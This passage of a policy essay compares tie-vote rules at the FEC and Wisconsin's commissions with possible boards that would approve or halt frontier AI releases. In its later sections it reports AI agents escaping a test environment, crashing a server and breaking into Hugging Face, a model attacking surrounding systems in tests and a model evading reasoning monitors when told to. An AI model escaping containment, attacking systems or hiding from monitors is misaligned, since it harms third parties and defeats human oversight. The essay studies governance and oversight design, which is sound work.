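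Since mid-2016, Wisconsin has had an Elections Commission and a separate Ethics Commission, which handles campaign finance. Each has six members, divided evenly between the parties, and needs four votes to act. Most of the evidence on these commissions comes from individual disputes.

In August 2020 the Wisconsin Elections Commission had to decide whether Howie Hawkins, the Green Party's presidential candidate, had collected the 2,000 valid signatures needed to get on the ballot. The commissioners agreed on 1,789 and split 3–3 on another 1,834, because his running mate had moved and some forms carried a different address for her. The tie kept Hawkins off the ballot, and the state Supreme Court declined by 4–3 to put him on it. The tie went against the person asking to go ahead, as it does when the FEC ties on a request for legal advice.

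Three years later, the three Democratic commissioners used the default deliberately. Meagan Wolfe's term as the commission's administrator was ending, and Republicans in the state Senate wanted the chance to reject her. The three Republican commissioners voted to nominate her for another term, but the Democrats abstained. The nomination failed for lack of a fourth vote, so the senators had no nominee to reject and Wolfe stayed. In 2025 the state Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the commissioners had no duty to replace her.

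The Ethics Commission has shown that an evenly divided body can pursue a prominent campaign finance case. In February 2024 it recommended felony charges against one of Donald Trump's fundraising committees and a Republican state legislator over an attempt to unseat Robin Vos, the Republican speaker of the state Assembly. The case is a limited test of partisanship, because the alleged victim was also a Republican leader.

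The two periods are hard to compare. The judges served for about eight years and became famous for one investigation, and the new commissions divided the old board's work between them. Both designs required four votes out of six, so the difference between them is in how members were appointed. Wisconsin's experience supports the view that the choice of members can matter as much as the number of members and votes required, but it does not show which members enforced the law better.

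### Bills to change the FEC

Critics of the FEC have proposed commissions of three, five and seven members. Garrett mentions H.R. 2931, a 2015 House bill that would have created a five-member commission whose chair had stronger enforcement powers. The bill did not become law.

The best-known attempt was H.R. 1, the For the People Act, a Democratic bill on voting, ethics and campaign finance. It would have cut the FEC to five members, with no more than two from any party, so at least one would have been an independent or a member of a third party. A majority of three could then have acted.

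Opponents raised the usual objection to a fifth seat, that a president could fill it with an ally from outside his party. The bill would have created an advisory panel to suggest nominees, but the president would not have had to follow its advice. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removing commissioners has since strengthened the objection, because a president who can dismiss the fifth member has more influence over how that member votes.

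Smith pointed to a provision that delayed the new structure until after the next presidential election, and suggested that a cynic might see in it a House majority hoping to gain control of the agency. The delay can also be defended, since in early 2019 nobody knew who would win in 2020, and people who don't know who will hold a power have a reason to design it fairly. But the sponsors were plainly unwilling to let President Trump choose the new members, which lends some support to Smith's case against a deciding vote.

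H.R. 1 was meant to end ties at the FEC, though at the expense of consensus. The House passed it in March 2019 by 234 to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The House passed it again in March 2021. That June, the Senate divided 50–50 on whether to begin debate on a version of the bill, ten votes short of the 60 required by a Senate rule that, like the FEC's voting rule, favors inaction.

Its successor, the Freedom to Vote Act, kept the six seats but changed the outcome of a tie. An investigation now needs four commissioners' votes. Under the bill, career staff would decide whether a complaint gave reason to believe that someone had broken the law, and their finding would stand unless a majority of the commissioners overruled it. If the commissioners split 3–3 on the General Counsel's recommendation about Ruth Kessler's complaint against Ohio Futures, the recommendation would stand, whether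 it was to investigate or to dismiss.

The proposal answers part of Smith's objection to a fifth commissioner, because neither party would gain a majority. But staff whom no voter or senator chose would decide the closest cases, and both parties would have more reason to fight over who became General Counsel. Smith told Congress in 2019 that the pay for that job was so low that the FEC could hardly fill it. A bill that gives the General Counsel the deciding voice would need to raise the pay first.

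Vacancies are another problem, because if only two commissioners remain, they cannot cast the four votes needed to overrule the staff. A supporter could welcome this because investigations would continue while the commission lacks a quorum. An opponent would answer that it removes the commissioners' control when the agency is weakest.

The Freedom to Vote Act also failed in the Senate, where it won 49 of the 60 votes it needed in October 2021. A bill that included it fell short in January 2022, again with 49 votes. Sponsors reintroduced the Freedom to Vote Act in 2023, but it did not reach a vote on the Senate floor.

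### A model with numbers

If six commissioners each voted yes or no by tossing a fair coin, 20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes (31%) would be 3–3 ties, and 22 (34%) would have at least four yes votes. The commission would therefore open 34% of cases under the FEC's rule and 66% if ties counted as yes. A five-member board voting the same way would open 50%. If staff findings stood unless four commissioners objected, 66% of the cases that the staff wanted to pursue would go forward, along with 34% of those they wanted to dismiss.

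Real commissioners don't decide by coin toss, and those at the FEC rarely tied before 2008. To count mistakes, suppose that half of 1,000 complaints describe real violations. A wrongful action is opening a case against someone who broke no law, and a wrongful inaction is dropping a complaint about a real violation.

The first version of the model treats the commissioners as independent experts who each judge a complaint correctly 70% of the time. The second treats them as two blocs. The members of each bloc always vote together, and the blocs disagree on 200 of the 1,000 complaints, so 20% tie. Half of those 200 are valid. The fifth member of a smaller board, or the staff, judges these disputed complaints correctly 70% of the time. The other 800 have the same outcome under every rule, so the table leaves them out.

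| Rule | Independent experts: wrongful actions | Independent experts: wrongful inactions | Two blocs: wrongful actions | Two blocs: wrongful inactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEC's four-vote rule | 35 | 128 | 0 | 100 |
| Tie counts as yes | 128 | 35 | 100 | 0 |
| Five seats, three votes to act | 82 | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Staff finding stands unless four object | 63 | 63 | 30 | 30 |

With independent experts, the first three rules produce the same total, about 163 mistakes. Adding a sixth expert to a board of five doesn't make it more accurate overall. It creates ties, and the default outcome determines which kind of mistake they lead to. The staff rule makes fewer mistakes, 126, because the staff's view works like a seventh vote. That advantage depends on the staff judging independently and as well as the commissioners. It shrinks if the staff tend to make the same mistakes as the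 commissioners who hired them.

With two blocs, the FEC's rule misses all 100 valid complaints in dispute but brings no cases against innocent people. The ITC's rule pursues every disputed complaint, including those against innocent people. A fifth member or a competent staff makes 60 mistakes, fewer than under either rule, but 30 of them are cases against innocent people.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the two are equally bad, 60 mistakes are better than 100. If a wrongful action is more than two and a third times as bad as a wrongful inaction, the FEC's rule is better than the tiebreaker. That threshold is the odds that the tiebreaker is right, 70 to 30, so it rises with the tiebreaker's accuracy and would be four at 80%.

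The answer also depends on the share of disputed complaints that are valid, which nobody has measured at the FEC. If only 40 of the 200 were valid, the FEC's rule would lead to 40 mistakes. The same tiebreaker would still lead to 60, including 48 wrongful actions.

A tiebreaker loyal to one party can make mistakes that all favor that party. Suppose that each bloc protects its own party, that 100 of the disputed complaints accuse members of each party, and that half of each hundred are valid. If the fifth member always sides with Party A, the board opens every disputed case against Party B and none against Party A. It makes 50 wrongful actions against B and 50 wrongful inactions in favor of A. The FEC's four-vote rule also produces 100 mistakes, but spreads them evenly between the parties. Smith describes this danger of a partisan tiebreaker, which a count of mistakes would miss unless it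 also recorded whom they hurt.

The voting record since 2008 suggests that the blocs disagree about the law. If they do, a fifth member who shared the Republican commissioners' view would give the same results as the four-vote rule, and one who shared the Democrats' view would give the same results as treating a tie as a yes.

The model treats opening a case as a single decision, but the FEC votes several times before it can sue, and Congress could set a different threshold at each step. For example, it could let three votes open an investigation, as half the votes can at the ITC, and still require four for a settlement or a lawsuit. The FEC would then investigate all 200 disputed complaints, but it would penalize nobody unless the evidence persuaded at least one commissioner from the other bloc. The 100 innocent targets would still have to pay lawyers and hand over documents, and three commissioners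 of one party could open an investigation of the other party's candidate shortly before an election.

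## What the record implies for boards that would authorize high-stakes AI decisions

Nobody needs the FEC's approval to run a campaign advertisement, so when the commissioners tie, the advertisement stays on the air. Some companies, officials and researchers now want boards to oversee the most capable AI systems. Such a board would often decide whether an activity may begin, so a tie could block it.

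A permission decision is one that an activity needs before it may begin or continue. A stopping decision is one needed to halt or punish an activity that otherwise goes on. A city health department makes a permission decision when it licenses a new restaurant and a stopping decision when it closes an existing one. If the officials can't agree, the new restaurant stays shut and the existing one stays open.

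A company might need an AI board's approval to train a new model, release a finished one, or resume work after an accident. The board might also have to order the shutdown of a system that people already use.

### Who can say yes or no today

OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee with authority over releases, at least on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured in October 2025, the committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. It can also halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.

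Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the four-member committee. He told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases", but would not say whether it had ever done so. He later testified in a lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had slowed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but points out that the members serve part-time and that there is no public evidence that any staff help them oversee the company.

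The memorandum contains no voting rule for the committee, and OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The committee has four members, so it could split 2–2. A tie on a motion to approve a release blocks the release, while a tie on a motion to halt it lets it go ahead. The memorandum gives the committee both powers, so the outcome of a tie could depend on how someone worded the motion.

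Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. A model with High capability in an area such as cyberattacks needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

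Other companies have promised less. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred name for AI). Each company agreed to control its models' dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, establishes no common auditor or testing method. A board committee might delay a release by insisting on repairs, but the accord doesn't require the committee's approval.

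The federal government has no veto under these arrangements either. A June 2026 executive order calls for companies to provide a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in a draft, Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. That framework is voluntary too, according to the law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). In October Trump launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which has 120 days to report on risks. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no role for it in enforcing the accord.

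Some proposals go further. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the U.S. government should take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. If it did, Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve or refuse new training runs and any expansion of what a system may do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each company first publish who can stop a project and later give an outside supervisor that power.

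| Body | Status in October 2026 | Power over training or release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Exists | Recommends; leadership decides |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Exists | Approval right, and power to halt a release |
| Board committees under the White House accord | Promised | Receive reports and see that problems get fixed |
| Super Intelligence Force | Exists | Reports to the president |
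| Board in Hastings-Woodhouse's state-run project | Proposal | Approves or refuses, with legal force |
| Supervisor in Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan | Proposal | Can order a stop |

Trump has also said he is considering a ten-member committee on AI safety. He named no members and did not explain how it would work, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. If the committee votes, its even number of seats will allow ties.

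### The argument from the FEC

Someone who distrusts evenly divided boards could argue from the FEC's record like this:

1. A board with half its seats for each party and a four-vote rule will deadlock often.
2. A deadlocked board does nothing.
3. When the board does nothing, the dangerous activity goes on.
4. Such a board would therefore fail to control dangerous AI.

An evenly divided board does not necessarily deadlock often. Deadlock at the FEC went from rare to common under an unchanged rule, and an AI board might go years with few ties if the people who chose its members wanted agreement. There is no good way to estimate the rate in advance, because OpenAI's committee, the closest existing example, keeps its proceedings confidential.

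When the FEC deadlocks, it does nothing on the day of the vote. But Congress can choose another default, as it did when it made a tie at the International Trade Commission count as a yes. Members can also return to a question, as the FEC's commissioners did after they tied on the deepfake petition. An AI company that needed a board's permission would have a strong reason to offer better safeguards and ask again after a tie, whereas someone accused before the FEC has no reason to seek another vote because the tie already favors them.

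Members who oppose a release would have less reason to bargain. Weintraub complained that at the FEC the advantage always falls to those who want to do less. On a permission board it would fall to those who want to allow less, and members in favor of a release would have nothing to offer them.

The main objection to the argument is that a deadlock doesn't always let the activity continue. It does at the FEC because the agency decides whether to stop activities. Where the law requires approval before an activity starts, a failed vote blocks it. The FEC has little experience with such approvals. Its advisory opinions look like permissions, but a requester who doesn't get one may still go ahead at its own risk. Wisconsin's tie over the Green Party candidate's signatures is a better example, since it kept him off the ballot.

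So the critic's conclusion does not follow for permission decisions, and a board that ties too often might hold back AI systems that are safe and useful. Rosenbacke and colleagues want more people to be able to say no, but they warn against acting like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing sick patients.

The objection is incomplete, however, because a company needs permission only if someone first decides that its model falls under the rule. The FEC's commissioners split repeatedly over whether nonprofits had to register as political committees, and an AI board could deadlock in the same way. If it needed four votes to find that a model was dangerous enough to require permission, three members could allow the model's release without permission by voting that the rule did not apply.

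This is a realistic worry because the finding involves judgment. Under OpenAI's framework, the decision on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold reflects both test results and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A statute could avoid the problem by requiring permission for every model above a certain size unless four members exempt it, but size is a rough guide to danger. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that researchers don't understand well how the computing power used in training relates to what a model can do, so she would combine a size threshold with regular reports and a list of specific abilities.

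### Three votes in 2026

Suppose Congress had created a six-member AI board in 2025, with three members from each party and the FEC's four-vote rule, and the board had split 3–3 on each of three questions, two of which OpenAI actually faced in the summer of 2026.

The first question is whether to allow the release of GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra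 on September 3 and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Each side of a divided board could have argued its case from OpenAI's own publications. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another OpenAI test, which tempts a model to attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task, Sol without its usual safeguards attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra has more control than Sol over the written reasoning that monitoring systems read. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

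If release requires four votes, the tie keeps Astra off the market. Security teams can't use it to find and repair flaws, and everyone else keeps using Sol, which is worse at hacking but, by OpenAI's measurements, easier to misuse and more likely to break rules. A refusal therefore has safety downsides as well as commercial ones. It also leaves Astra on OpenAI's computers, where thieves could steal it or employees misuse it, unless the company needs permission for internal use too.

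The members might next look for four votes for something narrower, just as FEC commissioners have often settled for a minor charge after tying on a serious one. A release without the advanced cyber features would be an obvious compromise, and it is close to what OpenAI did on its own.

The second question is whether to restart a training run. In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and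 restarted it on August 28, after adding security requirements.

If the restart needed four votes, the tie would keep the run on hold, perhaps for good. But if the board had originally ordered a two-week pause that expired automatically, extending it would need four votes, and the same 3–3 split would let the run go ahead. OpenAI's lawyers and the board members would know this, so they would argue over the wording of the pause order on the day of the incident, when they knew least about what had happened.

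An earlier restart mattered more. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and the attack on Hugging Face followed that month. If the law had required four yes votes to resume, a tie might have prevented the attack. But probably no one would have asked the board. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorized traffic in May but, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

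The third question, whether to halt a system already in public use, is hypothetical. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has deactivated an unnamed model that played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI had never released that model. If criminals found a reliable way around Astra's safeguards in the spring of 2027 and the board split 3–3 on a motion to withdraw it, Astra would stay on sale, just as Ohio Futures went on running its advertisements.

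The members who vote no might have good reasons, since by then many businesses would depend on the model. Still, it is odd that a uniform four-vote rule makes the board strictest when it has the least information. In September, with no evidence from public use and no customers who relied on Astra, three members could keep it off the market. In spring, the same three cannot remove it even with evidence of actual harm.

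When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt therefore stops the activity, whereas at the FEC three commissioners' doubts are enough to prevent any action.

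Empty seats would have similar effects on all three questions. If only three members remained, the board could neither approve a model nor withdraw one. Companies with approved systems could keep selling them, while newcomers waited. That would at least give powerful companies a reason to press the president and the Senate for new members, as companies probably have at the International Trade Commission. A board with only stopping powers would lack that support, because the companies it oversaw would be better off without it.

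### Where the comparison is weak

FEC commissioners judge the campaigns of the parties that chose them. AI companies are not parties, and the disagreements about AI in 2026 did not divide neatly along party lines. For example, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety testing team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called such warnings alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*.

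An AI board could still split by party later. The FEC's blocs hardened after party leaders began choosing nominees for their views, and the same could happen with AI if one party came to favor speed and the other caution.

The opposite danger, too much agreement, may be greater at first. Party balance protects against partisan abuse but not against mistakes that both parties make. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. If members from both parties believed the country had to beat China, they would approve releases 6–0, and neither the even split nor the four-vote rule would slow anything down.

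Money could divide or bias an AI board more than party affiliation does. OpenAI has appointed two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who run companies that it profiles on its website as customers. Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible conflict of interest. The FEC's structure has no remedy for this, because its limit on members from one party wouldn't stop a company from winning support in both parties.

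An AI board would also have less time than the FEC, which has five years to bring a case. A board that met weekly could have kept up as OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra was Critical, which took 25 days. It would have been too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted a weekend and which OpenAI did not trace to its own models for about a week. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a U.S. intelligence system that cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Faster communication would help a board too, but even one hour may be too long to wait for six people to vote on an emergency halt.

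Deciding what to keep secret is harder for AI than for campaign finance. The FEC publishes its file once a case closes, and the reasons in it rarely endanger anyone. During one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found and used two unknown security flaws, which the company was still reporting to the software's maintainers when it described the test. A board that published its full reasons then could have helped attackers. But a board that hides the vote itself invites the trouble the FEC had in the Heritage Action case. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a workable rule, under which a board may keep the contents of a decision record secret but never its existence.

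Finally, people would try harder to get around a deadlocked permission board than a deadlocked FEC. The losers in an FEC tie are usually complainants, who can sue, but those in a tie over Astra would include a company with enormous financial commitments. Anthropic alone made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, according to an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. Such a company might use the blocked model internally, release it abroad, or argue that a small change made it a new model outside the rule.

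Companies also adjust the rules they set for themselves. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them, provided it admits this publicly and stays more careful than the rival. OpenAI also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without having done so. But the company also delayed its own research, at what it called great cost, when no outside body could have forced it to.

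### Design choices and what they cost

The difference between permitting and stopping suggests different thresholds. Suppose a six-member board needs four votes to release a model, so at most two members can have voted against any release that went ahead. If two votes were enough to order a halt, those two members could reverse the release immediately. If a halt takes three votes, at least one supporter of the release must change their mind. Under the FEC's rule, a halt would take four votes, so at least two supporters would have to switch.

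On a six-member board, if permission takes *p* votes, a halt should take 7 − *p*. Any single member could later stop a release that had needed all six votes. This resembles the practice Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow from rocket launches, where a "no-go" from any station holds the launch. But easier halts make approvals less dependable. A company could build a business on a 4–2 vote and lose it when one member retires. With a halt threshold of three, one party's members could also halt a company that had supported the other party, the abuse the FEC's design exists to prevent.

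Expiring permissions would achieve something similar without anyone having to collect votes for a halt. If Astra's approval lasted six months, its continued sale in the spring would need a new approval, and a 3–3 vote would end it. But if the FEC had issued six-month permits, the last ones, from April 2025, would have expired by the end of October, and every holder would have had to stop because a few commissioners had left. Three members could also use an approaching expiry date to extract unrelated concessions. A milder rule would restrict an expired permission to narrower access, such as approved security testers only, while the board kept trying to agree.

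In an emergency, staff need the power to halt a system without waiting for the board, which can overrule them afterward. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works roughly this way inside the company. Hastings-Woodhouse would let both technical staff and leaders order emergency pauses in a government project. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the idea to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker can pull without punishment to stop the whole factory.

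This arrangement gives much of the board's power to unelected staff, and false alarms would interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Staff may also hesitate to use the power, as the advice of June 27 suggests. The board would still need a default outcome for when it cannot reach a decision. If overruling the staff takes four votes, the system stays off when the board ties or loses its quorum. If a staff halt expires after two weeks unless four members confirm it, the system comes back on after a tie. The expiring halt seems better for a system that many people depend on, and the indefinite one for a system that nobody outside the laboratory uses yet.

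Deadlines would keep members from blocking a decision by never holding a vote. One possible length is the month of government access in the June 2026 order. OpenAI's assessment of Astra would have fit within a month, though the company already knew the model well. A deadline also needs a default, either approval or refusal, and the members who prefer that outcome would only have to wait. Congress could send unresolved cases to a court, but that can be slow, as the long wait for a ruling in the Scott case shows.

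A tied vote could be more useful to outsiders if each side published its reasons and said what evidence would change its vote, so that a company knew what to fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record of a decision written before anyone acts on it, including the name of the person who made the decision and any warning that person overrode. The outside supervisor would read the full record and the public would read a summary, but the supervisor would not release the names of people who raised objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops.

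FEC commissioners often cited prosecutorial discretion once doing so could prevent judicial review, which is a reason for modest expectations of court oversight of an AI board. Its members would probably learn just as quickly which reasons a court would not examine. Congress could reduce the problem by listing the grounds on which members may refuse permission, though the list might omit dangers that emerge within a few years.

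Boards should have alternates ready before seats become vacant. On a federal board with binding powers, alternates would have to be properly appointed officers under *Buckley*, so the Senate would have to confirm them along with the members. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss members at will, so each alternate should come from the same party as the member being replaced. Otherwise a president could dismiss an opponent and automatically get a supporter in that seat. The drawbacks are a second set of political appointments and alternates who have followed few of the board's cases.

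Congress could instead let a majority of the remaining members act, but a president could then dismiss the other party's members and run the board through those who were left. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) identifies quorum and supermajority requirements as tools that Congress may still have to limit a president's control of agencies. It adds that they can keep an agency from acting quickly, "or at all". On a permission board, a quorum rule would also let a Senate majority block every new model in the country by refusing to confirm members.

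Nobody has published results from an AI board that used any of these arrangements. The most useful evidence could come from OpenAI, which still has to publish its first annual report on its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include in the report when and how the committee delayed releases and what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. Even a list of the committee's votes and their dates would help show whether ties happen.

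### When a two-party veto makes sense

Smith's argument that ties prevent partisan abuse is stronger for a government-controlled AI system than for campaign finance, because the system could do far more for whoever directed it. Hastings-Woodhouse includes "internal power grabs" among the crises that a state-run project should plan for. The board of technical experts she proposes would be well placed to judge whether a model was safe. Whether a president's staff wanted the model for a legitimate purpose is a political question, and board members from the other party would have more reason to ask it.

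Suppose officials wanted to let such a system search Americans' private messages and said they were looking for foreign spies. If four of six members had to approve, and the members split 3–3 by party, the system would not get the messages. The refusal might let some spies escape, but a wrong approval could be much worse, because a faction that used the system against its opponents might stay in power and replace the board. In the earlier voting model, the four-vote rule did better than a tiebreaker when a wrong approval was much worse than a wrong refusal, as it would be if approval led to a seizure of power.

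The rule would need better protection than the FEC's, which a president could defeat by appointing loyal independents. Congress could require four yes votes, including at least one from a member recommended by Democratic leaders in Congress and one from a member recommended by Republican leaders. This would turn the custom of following such recommendations into law, but it would let either party block everything by recommending no one. It might also raise a constitutional objection, since *Buckley* limits Congress's role in appointments.

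The veto should apply to giving a system new powers but not to taking them away. If ending an abuse took four votes, three members loyal to the people committing it could protect it indefinitely. It would be safer to let any three members suspend a use of the system, and perhaps any two inspect the records of its actions. The opposition could misuse those powers to harass an administration or delay a military operation, so a suspension might need to expire within days unless a court or a fourth member upheld it.

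All this assumes that officials would ask the board and obey the answer. People planning to seize power might do neither. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the authority to stop a system from the technical ability to do so, and a board needs both. Its members could test whether they have both before a crisis by ordering a halt as a drill, with independent observers checking whether the system stopped.
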